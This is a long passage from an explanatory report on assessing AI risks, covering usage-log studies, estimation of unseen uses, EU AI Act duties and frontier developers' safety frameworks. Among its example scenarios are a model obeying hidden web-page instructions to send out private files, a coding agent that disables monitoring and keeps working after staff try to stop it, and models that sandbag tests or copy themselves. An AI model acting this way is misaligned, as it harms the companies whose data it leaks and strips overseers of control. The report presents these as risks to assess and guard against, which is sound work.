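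Analysts can trace such paths forward from a capability or backward from a loss. Working backward is a useful check because an analyst who starts from a loss, such as a leak of medical records, will look for every route to it, including those that do not begin with the chatbot's most impressive abilities.

For each scenario, the assessor chooses one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood. The likelihood bands are wide because nobody has the data for precise figures. The likelihood of a simple misuse scenario is the product of three probabilities: the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02, the result is 0.0018, or about 1 in 560 over the period assessed. A capability is therefore only the first step toward harm, though developers often use capability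 thresholds to decide when to add safeguards.

Evidence for one step should not be treated as evidence for the whole path. If testers get past a filter in 30% of attempts, that figure helps to estimate the chance of getting past the filter, but it is not the probability of harm. The steps may also depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. Ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be related. A more capable model could make an attack both easier to attempt and more likely to succeed, in which case multiplying independent estimates would understate the risk.

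The estimates are no better than the evidence behind them. Tests show that a capability exists more reliably than they show how often people will use it to do harm. Incident reports often leave out what the AI contributed, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier cases to calibrate against. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates are subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible. They ask assessors to record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence and how far the result would change if an assumption were wrong, so that a reviewer can at least see where to disagree.

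The listed examples can also narrow what assessors imagine, and a deep assessment takes more time and expertise than many organisations have. In 2025 the method was an early version of a spreadsheet, undergoing its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked its structure, but Wisakanto and colleagues left studies of its coverage and consistency for later. They also let assessors decide when they have considered enough scenarios, as long as the assessors write down their reasons.

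### What the chatbot logs show

After release, analysts can replace some of this guesswork with records of what people do. *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a study in which OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises the main shares of use.

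Anthropic publishes similar studies. For the *Economic Index March 2026 Report*, it sampled a million conversations from its chatbot and its programming interface. By the *Economic Index June 2026 Report*, it was sampling continuously. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead paid ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories.

| Study | Sample | How it sorted use | Some of the shares |
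|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 topics, gathered into broader groups (shares are for the groups) | Practical guidance about 29%; seeking information up from 14% to 24%; writing down from 36% to 24% |
| Anthropic, March report | 1 million conversations, 5–12 February 2026 | A fixed list of job tasks; work, personal or coursework | On the chatbot: coding 35%; personal use 42%, up from 35% in November; coursework 12%, down from 19% |
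| Anthropic, June report | Conversations sampled every day in spring 2026 | More than 30 types of output | Explanations 17%; documents and reports 15%; guidance 11% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, December 2022 to February 2026 | The companies' categories, plus topics found in the data | Personal use 55–64%, depending on the country |

The shares cannot be compared directly, because the studies cover different products and count different things, but analysts can still use them to check their expectations. An analyst who thinks of chatbots mainly as office tools might overlook personal use, which is common in both companies' products.

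Some uses make up a stable share of the total, while the shares of others change quickly. Coding made up 36% of Claude use in Anthropic's September 2025 report and 35% in February 2026. In the donated ChatGPT histories, conversations in which people express themselves, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, rose over about three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. An analyst who relied on early logs would have paid too little attention to these conversations.

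The categories also limit what can be learned from the logs. Anthropic found that almost every task in its February sample had appeared in an earlier one. But the company was matching conversations to a fixed list of job tasks, so the result shows only that few new items on the list turned up. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella drew topics from the data, they found uses that OpenAI's categories had merged into broader ones. These uses included health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers' volunteers were people who do paid online piecework, two-thirds of them men, so the study is better evidence that these uses exist than of how common they are in each country.

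Two conversations in the same category can also carry different hazards. In its June report, Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of conversation, while a typical session that produced one in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, had a single human prompt. The Claude Code user had far fewer chances to catch a mistake along the way.

Outsiders can do little to correct the categories, because the companies release summary statistics and keep the conversations private. A developer may have no logs if people download its model and run it themselves, and a new product has none before its release.

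### Estimating what the logs have missed

An analyst with a sample of requests can estimate how much use falls outside the categories seen so far. The Good-Turing formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does this with a simple count:

chance that the next request falls in an unseen category ≈ categories seen exactly once ÷ requests in the sample

If one request is removed at random from the sample, its category will be missing from the rest only if that request was its sole example. The chance of this is the number of categories seen once divided by the sample size. If the next request comes from the same mix, its category should be new about as often, which is why the method works.

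Suppose an analyst sorts 10,000 requests and finds 250 categories that appear exactly once (these figures are invented). The formula puts the share of requests in categories the analyst has never seen at 250 ÷ 10,000, or 2.5%. If the product receives 100 million requests a day, that is about 2.5 million requests. The formula gives the combined share of the unseen categories, but not how many there are or what they contain.

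The estimate depends heavily on how finely the analyst sorts requests. If a million conversations were sorted into OpenAI's 24 topics, every topic would probably appear many times, and the estimate would be zero because the list is short. If every distinct wording counted as its own category, almost every request would be new. The analyst can set the categories with the same rule used for splitting classes, which groups requests that raise the same hazards and need the same safeguards.

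Heavy users can also distort the count. If one person asks about the same obscure medicine 40 times, that category no longer looks rare. Sampling one request per person avoids this, but the estimate then reflects the range of users better than the volume of traffic.

### When the estimate misleads

The formula works only if tomorrow's requests come from the same mix as the sample, and often they don't. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common on Anthropic's products as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in February would have given little warning of that increase. The mix also changes within a week. The personal share of conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions and seek more emotional support, so the pharmacy would get a misleading picture if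 it sampled only during office hours.

New features cause larger shifts in use. If the pharmacy lets its chatbot place orders, customers will start making requests that would have been pointless before, and the old sample of requests contains none of them.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption by looking for requests that the defenders have not prepared for, and when one fails they try another. A method that works may spread to thousands of people within a day, even if it never appeared in the sample. The 2.5% in the example is an estimate for ordinary traffic and sets no upper bound on what an attacker will find.

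The formula also counts requests, but a hazard analysis has to estimate harm. If requests in the unseen categories were on average 100 times as harmful as the others, the unseen 2.5% would account for about 72% of the expected harm. Nobody knows the true ratio, but dangerous requests could well be rarer than requests for recipes, so a small share of traffic is weak evidence of a small risk.

Even a large sample can miss a use that matters. A use that makes up one request in a million would occur about 100 times a day on a product with 100 million daily requests. A sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it, and a sample of a million has about a 63% chance.

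Uncommon uses need not be criminal. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues found that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use, which had measurable effects on well-being. In their trial, small talk was the main category whose share grew as people used the chatbot more. An analyst who looks only at average shares could overlook the people for whom emotional use matters most.

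### An order of work and a test for stopping

The four substitutes work best in an order that lets each one correct the others.

1. Write the envelope and note beside each limit what enforces it. If nothing does, treat use beyond that limit as foreseeable misuse.
2. Sort the uses and misuses into classes, splitting any class whose members need different hazards or safeguards.
3. Take each severe loss and work backward to the uses that could cause it. Then work forward from every tool and data source that the product can reach. Do this before release, and do not drop a scenario merely because it seems rare.
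4. Release the product to a limited group and compare the classes with real requests from different days and different kinds of user. Estimate what is still missing, and return to the earlier steps when something unexpected turns up.

A developer with no particular product in mind can begin with the classes and the severe losses, using logs from its earlier models if it has any.

The team should agree on a stopping test before it starts, or it may stop only when the budget runs out. Common uses and severe losses need separate tests. For common uses, the team draws a fresh sample from a later period and from people it has not sampled before, then looks for requests that would add a hazard or a safeguard to the analysis. If 3,000 fresh requests contain none, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such requests is below 0.1%, since the upper limit is roughly three divided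 by the sample size. A pharmacy that receives 20,000 requests a day could still get up to 20 of these daily, and it has to judge whether that is acceptable.

For severe losses, a second team works backward from the same outcomes without seeing the first team's scenarios. If it finds a hazard or safeguard that the first team missed, the analysis continues. Otherwise, the analysis can stop for now, although both teams may have missed the same things. Protection against attackers should therefore include limits that hold whatever they type, such as denying the chatbot access to records it does not need.

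The answer can also go out of date. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend setting triggers for a new assessment, such as a major model update, a newly discovered attack or a scheduled review, and naming someone to start it. For the pharmacy, connecting the chatbot to prescription records would be reason enough for a new assessment, even if the model and the customers stayed the same.

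## What a model developer must cover under the EU AI Act

The methods described so far let analysts choose the boundary. In Europe, developers of the most advanced models have less freedom, because the EU AI Act specifies some of what their risk assessments must cover. A code of practice from July 2025 adds detail, including which versions of a model to test and which assumptions about its use to record.

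### Separate duties for models and products

The Act's rules for products depend largely on their intended purpose. Software that screens job applicants, for example, must meet stricter rules than a spam filter. A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in law, so its developer's duties depend on the model's capabilities and reach.

A developer that offers its model only inside its own chatbot still has duties for the model, because launching the chatbot generally counts as placing the model on the market too, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Companies that modify someone else's model take on these duties only in exceptional cases, under guidelines summarised in the Commission's *General FAQ*.

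Some of the duties in Articles 51 to 55 apply to every developer, and others apply only to developers of models with "systemic risk". The law firm Hogan Lovells lists both sets of duties in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

| Article | Who it concerns | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Developers of the most advanced models | The test for whether a model has systemic risk |
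| 52 | Developers whose models meet that test | Notifying the Commission, and the procedure for contesting the classification |
| 53 | All developers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for product builders, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| 54 | Developers based outside the EU | Appointing a representative in the EU |
| 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Testing the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from theft |

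Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies and people that use the model.

Because capabilities are hard to compare directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

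The threshold measures how much computation went into training the model, which is weak evidence of what people will do with it. A smaller model with powerful tools and millions of users could fall below it. The European Commission can therefore designate other models as posing systemic risk after considering their tested capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes this process.

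The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. Their statement is on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

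### A voluntary way to comply

The central duty in *Article 55* is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The duty covers risks from a model's development, release and use, but the Article does not specify how to find those risks or how many products to consider.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure in its Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments, each divided into measures, and several appendices. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the chapter, and companies and civil society commented on it over several rounds.

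The code is voluntary, and following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A developer that does not follow the code still has the same duties under the Act, and Article 55 requires it to follow a recognised European standard or show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

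### The model and what surrounds it

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can search the web, run code and operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The developer will use the model in its own coding assistant and sell other companies access to it through an online interface. Training the model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold.

Under recital (b), the safety chapter concerns developers of models "and not AI systems". But the recital extends the assessment to the design of the surrounding system, the other software that may contain the model, and how much computing power the model has when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee these. They are included because they change what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

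Computing resources can greatly affect the risk. If the model breaks into a practice network in 2% of attempts, a tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail. An attacker who has enough computing power for 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one works, has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance of getting in, or about 87%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a test of single attempts would still understate the risk.

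The word "model" in the chapter can also cover several versions that differ in their tools, safeguards or fine-tuning. For risk assessment, it generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

The developer in the example therefore has at least three versions of its model to consider: the one in its coding assistant, the one it rents out, and an internal one without training to refuse dangerous requests. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities (Measure 7.3).

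### From a long list of risks to a short one

Under Measure 2.1, the developer first compiles a broad list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples such as major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental damage. It also consults past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

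For the computer-using model, the list might include these three:

- A web page contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them and sends out private files from thousands of companies.
- The model writes job advertisements that discourage older applicants.
- The model enters the wrong amount on one firm's invoice.

The developer then narrows the list using the Act's definition of systemic risk. The stolen files are a good candidate, because the risk depends on an advanced ability to work unsupervised in other people's accounts, and one attack could reach many companies. The invoice error is too small and local to qualify. The job advertisements are harder to classify. They could affect many people, but much weaker models can write them too, so a developer might conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

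Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk to help the developer judge where each risk comes from: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 features of the model's setup and surroundings. The last group includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of businesses and people using the model, and interactions with other AI. An analyst who looked only at the bare model would miss most of these. The number of users, for example, belongs to the widest of the four boundaries, which covers all deployments together. The developer has to consider how the number of deployments could turn one fault into a large-scale loss, but does not have to analyse every deployment.

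Whatever else it finds, the developer must also include four risks from Appendix 1.4:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

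These four risks are a minimum, and a developer that considers only them has done half of what Measure 2.1 requires. The four risks are also very broad. Loss of control, for instance, is a hazard in the STPA sense, and the developer still has to work out how it might arise.

Measure 2.2 calls for risk scenarios. For cyber offence, the developer might describe a criminal group that rents the model, connects it to network-scanning tools and uses it to break into hundreds of hospitals. For loss of control, it might describe a coding agent that disables a customer's monitoring to finish a task, then keeps working after staff try to stop it. The developer then models each scenario's path to harm in more detail and estimates its probability and severity, in words or numbers.

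Measure 2.2, a single sentence, requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail. One developer might write five for cyber offence and another fifty, and both could believe they had complied. The second-team check for severe losses would help. The code does not require this check, but it does require outside evaluators in most cases, and they could do it if the developer asked them to review the scenarios as well as the test results.

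### Tests that match the expected use

Asking a computer-using model in a plain chat window to describe an attack measures what the model knows, but not what it can do with a browser, a password and several hours. Appendix 3.2 addresses this gap with two minimum standards for drawing out a model's abilities.

Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If those people could write their own software around the model, or retrain it to stop refusing, the testers need to try these things too. Otherwise, the model could look safer only because the testers were less determined than the people who would misuse it.

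The tests must also "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model tools equivalent to those it would have in use. The developer works out that context from integrations it plans or is considering for its own model. It must also look at products built on similar models, if it knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use".

The rule about similar models can require a developer to test for uses it never planned. Suppose the developer knows that companies already use a competitor's model to manage office networks, with permission to create accounts and change passwords. No company uses the developer's own model this way yet, but one could. The developer therefore has to test its model with equivalent permissions, perhaps on a copy of an office network.

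A developer could avoid some of these tests by blocking the use. If its interface prevented the model from controlling other companies' administrator accounts, the developer would have a better reason to exclude that context. A prohibition in its terms of service would be weaker evidence because customers can ignore it.

Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. Evaluators need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Independent external evaluators must take part unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed.

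A developer can claim that exception only if the new model creates no materially different risk scenario, scores at most negligibly higher on relevant short tests, and has no known difference, such as a new tool, that could materially increase the risk. A smaller chat version of the computer-using model might qualify, but a version that could also make payments probably would not, even with identical test scores.

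### Putting assumptions in writing

The developer sends its results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. Under Measure 7.3, the developer must explain in the report "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used and integrated". It must also describe how it expects people to use the model, why the remaining risks are acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification.

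The most useful entries are specific enough for someone to check. "Customers will use the model responsibly" is of little help. For the computer-using model, a good entry might read:

> We assume that product builders will ask a person to approve any change to a user account. We have confirmed this for our own coding assistant but not for other products. If builders remove the approval step, our estimate for large-scale account theft will be too low.

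This is close to what safety engineers call an assumption of use, a condition that a component's maker relied on and that anyone who builds the component into a product must meet. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office. Product builders, who need to keep the approval step, may see only a published summary, if the developer has to publish one. Article 53 requires the developer to give product builders information about the model, so a careful developer would repeat the assumption in that information.

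Writing the assumption down also makes it easier to notice when it fails. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened, for instance by a material change in the model's tools or in the products that use it (Measure 7.6). If the developer adds a payment tool and the change triggers an update, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the tool, but if a product builder adds one, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the change. Customers could therefore be using the new product for weeks before anyone reassesses the risk.

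For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update is a chance to check whether the old assumptions still hold, which matters when nobody has told the developer about a new product that uses the model.

### Harms that the definition leaves out

Many serious harms do not depend on the most advanced capabilities. The pharmacy chatbot could tell a parent to give a toddler too much paracetamol, and a weak model might be more likely to make that mistake than a strong one. A developer could reasonably leave this risk out of its systemic-risk assessment, so the Model Report is not evidence that the chatbot gives safe doses. Product safety rules or other laws may still apply.

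How much the definition leaves out depends on the meaning of "specific to". On a strict reading, a risk counts only if less advanced models could not create it. On a looser reading, it also counts if advanced capabilities make it much worse. For example, criminals made fraudulent phone calls long before AI, but a model that can hold thousands of convincing conversations at once could increase their scale.

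The code supports both readings. It requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and treats growth with capability as only a contributing feature. Yet the possible sources of systemic risk it lists include biased output and false statements, which are common in weaker models. In their statement, the chairs favoured a narrow approach and wanted the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. That would keep a small regulator focused on the most dangerous models, but it would also make it easier for a developer to exclude a widespread harm by pointing out that an older model can cause it too.

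A harm could also drop out of the definition without becoming any rarer, because an ability that only the best models have this year may be ordinary next year. This is less of a problem for the four named risks, which a developer with Article 55 duties must assess in any case. The developer should record why it excluded any other risk, so that a reviewer can tell whether it considered the risk unlikely or considered it serious but a matter for another law.

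The standard for theft moves in a similar way. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model's weights. The exemption covers only security, so the developer still has to consider what its own model could do in the products that use it.

### Products that the developer did not foresee

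A developer must consider only the products it knows about or could reasonably foresee. It must describe how its model fits into other software only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information" (Measure 10.1). This limit is fair, since no company can describe software it does not know about. But it also gives a developer a reason to ask fewer questions about products that use its model, because each one it learns about could require more testing.

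Developers must gather information about a model after its release. Suggested methods include user surveys, incident reports, and searches of public forums and software repositories. Developers must also make it easier for product builders and others to report serious incidents. The monitoring duty is firmer for the developer's own products. A developer that runs a coding assistant, for example, must monitor the model inside it. For other companies' products, the developer can choose among the suggested methods, and it may have little direct information once people can download the model.

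A use should not count as unforeseeable just because the developer did not know about it. Suppose an engineer at a water company connects the computer-using model to the controls for the company's pumps. The developer has never heard of the company and could not have predicted that particular product, but it could have predicted the class of use, because Appendix 1.3 lists access to critical infrastructure as a source of risk. A developer that looks for classes of use in this way is much more likely to cover unfamiliar products than one that waits for customers to describe them.

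Some products will still not fit any sensible list of classes, and some combinations of products will be dangerous even though each product was foreseeable by itself. The code handles these cases mainly through monitoring and updates, which may be enough when a fault causes harm slowly. But an update will come too late for a cyber-attack that spreads in an afternoon, so the developer has to rely on limits that apply to all products, such as blocking certain tools or suspending accounts.

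### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its announcement. Through the AI Office, it can now request documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

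The Commission can go further in extreme cases. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can request the records that a developer made under Articles 53 and 55, along with any other information it needs to judge compliance. A developer that leaves a common use out of its tests may therefore have to show the Commission the assumption that placed that use outside the system boundary. The Commission can fine developers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

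*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include risk assessment. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's safety questions to developers. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some of these questions bear on the system boundary, since monitoring can reveal unforeseen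 products and evaluators can test unfamiliar uses. But the topics Virkkunen named were mostly about safeguards, and she did not mention asking developers to justify which uses they had considered.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions and says that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not question all such developers because it was already in close contact with several.

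In November, the Commission asked more directly about risk assessment. In follow-up questions about recent incidents, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A request for information is not a finding that a developer has broken the law.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as test results. To check the results for the computer-using model, officials would need to repeat the developer's tests and also compare the tools used in them with the tools customers actually connect.

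## Choosing the harms: what developers' safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers began listing the harms they feared most before EU law required it. Since 2023 they have published these lists in safety frameworks, which are company policies for handling the most dangerous abilities their models might acquire. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' policies. Each developer chooses which harms its framework covers, and most have settled on a short list of catastrophes.

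The best-known frameworks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI's is at version 2, from April 2025, but the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rewrite followed the breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and signs that Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, was close to the framework's highest level for cyber-attacks.

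### Three short lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is about catastrophic risk, meaning harms on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic sets thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

- one that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- one that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19
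- one that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets, that could commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely
- one that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy and AI (for now, Anthropic tests only for AI research)

Neither cyber-attacks nor persuasion has a threshold. Anthropic has no fixed tests for adding a risk to the list, but it must state its criteria in each Risk Report, an assessment it publishes every three to six months.

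OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI is the most specific of the three companies about severity. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a fault that killed 500 people would not count on the basis of deaths alone.

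A risk has to pass five tests before OpenAI tracks it, and the news site The Decoder reports that it must pass all of them:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can build evaluations that follow the ability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the level above.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost with older tools.
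- **Immediate or irremediable:** the damage arrives at once, or nobody can repair it.

The measurability criterion is unlike the others, because a risk is no smaller when nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI needs the criterion because a threshold can trigger action only if someone can check whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI puts some less understood dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests to hide what they can do, into separate "research categories".

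Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices make a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or complete the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe risks" from the most advanced abilities. It sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, sorts the risks into two groups. The first is misuse, which includes cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second includes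 automated AI research and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. In April 2026 the company added another set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Harms tracked | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber-attacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
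| Severity required | Catastrophe, such as an existential threat | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe" harm |
| Tests for including a risk | Criteria stated in each Risk Report | Five tests, all of which the risk must pass | The company's own risk identification, leading to a level where severe harm becomes more likely |
| Thresholds | Four, one of which depends partly on use | High and Critical in each area | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
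| Unit assessed | The model's abilities, then the risk left after safeguards, across the models covered | The model with suitable tools, then its safeguards | The model's abilities, then its protections |

All three companies therefore assess first what a model could do without special protection, and then whether the protection is good enough. Anthropic's latest release, for example, has two names for one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A judgement about the model's abilities applies to both, but the remaining risk has to be judged separately for each.

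Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how heavily people rely on the AI and what they let it access, as well as on the model and its safeguards. The same model could therefore cross the threshold inside a major AI company but stay well below it in a bakery. However, none of the three companies sets out to assess every deployment of its model.

### Where manipulation belongs

A very persuasive AI system could help swing an election or talk an official into a disastrous decision. Whether a safety framework covers this danger has varied by company and year.

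OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the new tests. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

Persuasion would likely struggle to meet some of OpenAI's criteria. Propaganda tends to work slowly and on many people at once, so its harm is hard to measure and seldom immediate. The harm may not be new either, since propagandists managed without AI. The worst outcome could still be just as severe, but OpenAI's framework can exclude a risk that meets its severity requirement because the damage builds up gradually.

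Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the 2025 changes as a whole. Some praised the clearer categories and the attention to new threats, such as models that evade their safeguards, while others had concerns.

Five months later, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A representative told Axios that the company had built a new set of evaluations, including some with human participants. The risk is easier to test under this definition because it is narrower than "persuasion" in general, which nobody can measure. Researchers can measure, for example, whether people who talk to a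 model change a particular financial or medical decision more than people who don't.

Anthropic gave a third answer. It recognised the danger of highly persuasive models in a footnote to the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but said that the ability was not yet understood well enough to support commitments. The current version still has no threshold for persuasion.

OpenAI later addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices match new legal requirements, including California's law and the EU code, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. As a signatory of the code, OpenAI had to cover manipulation whether or not persuasion passed the company's own five tests.

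A reviewer who read only the Preparedness Framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI handles manipulation only through its usage rules. Anthropic also covers some legal requirements in separate documents. To know which harms a developer assesses, a reviewer now has to read both the voluntary framework and the compliance document.

### How a threshold stands in for a list of uses

The frameworks avoid the problem of listing uses by starting from what the model can do. The reasoning has three steps:

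1. A certain route to catastrophe requires the model to have a certain ability.
2. The model lacks that ability.
3. Therefore no product built on the model can lead to catastrophe by that route.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns whether a model helps novices make a known biological weapon. If novices with the model get no closer to making one than novices with older tools, the developer can set this route to harm aside for the pharmacy's chatbot, the law firm's drafting assistant and every product it doesn't know about. Unlike a sample of ordinary traffic, this result also covers attackers who look for unusual requests, because no wording can bring out an ability the model lacks.

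This argument is strong when the ability is a bottleneck for every attacker. Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons this way, as a model that can replace the scarce expertise "that is currently the primary barrier". If the barrier is somewhere else, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it is for biology, the argument is weaker. A model that is poor at science could still help an attacker by buying laboratory equipment.

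The conclusion also applies only to the route in question. A model that cannot help with a weapon may still be able to help with fraud, so a developer needs a separate threshold and separate tests for each kind of catastrophe it wants to exclude.

### When the tests are too weak

The second step, that the model lacks the ability, is the hardest to establish. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once, but when it fails, the cause may be a poor prompt rather than a missing ability.

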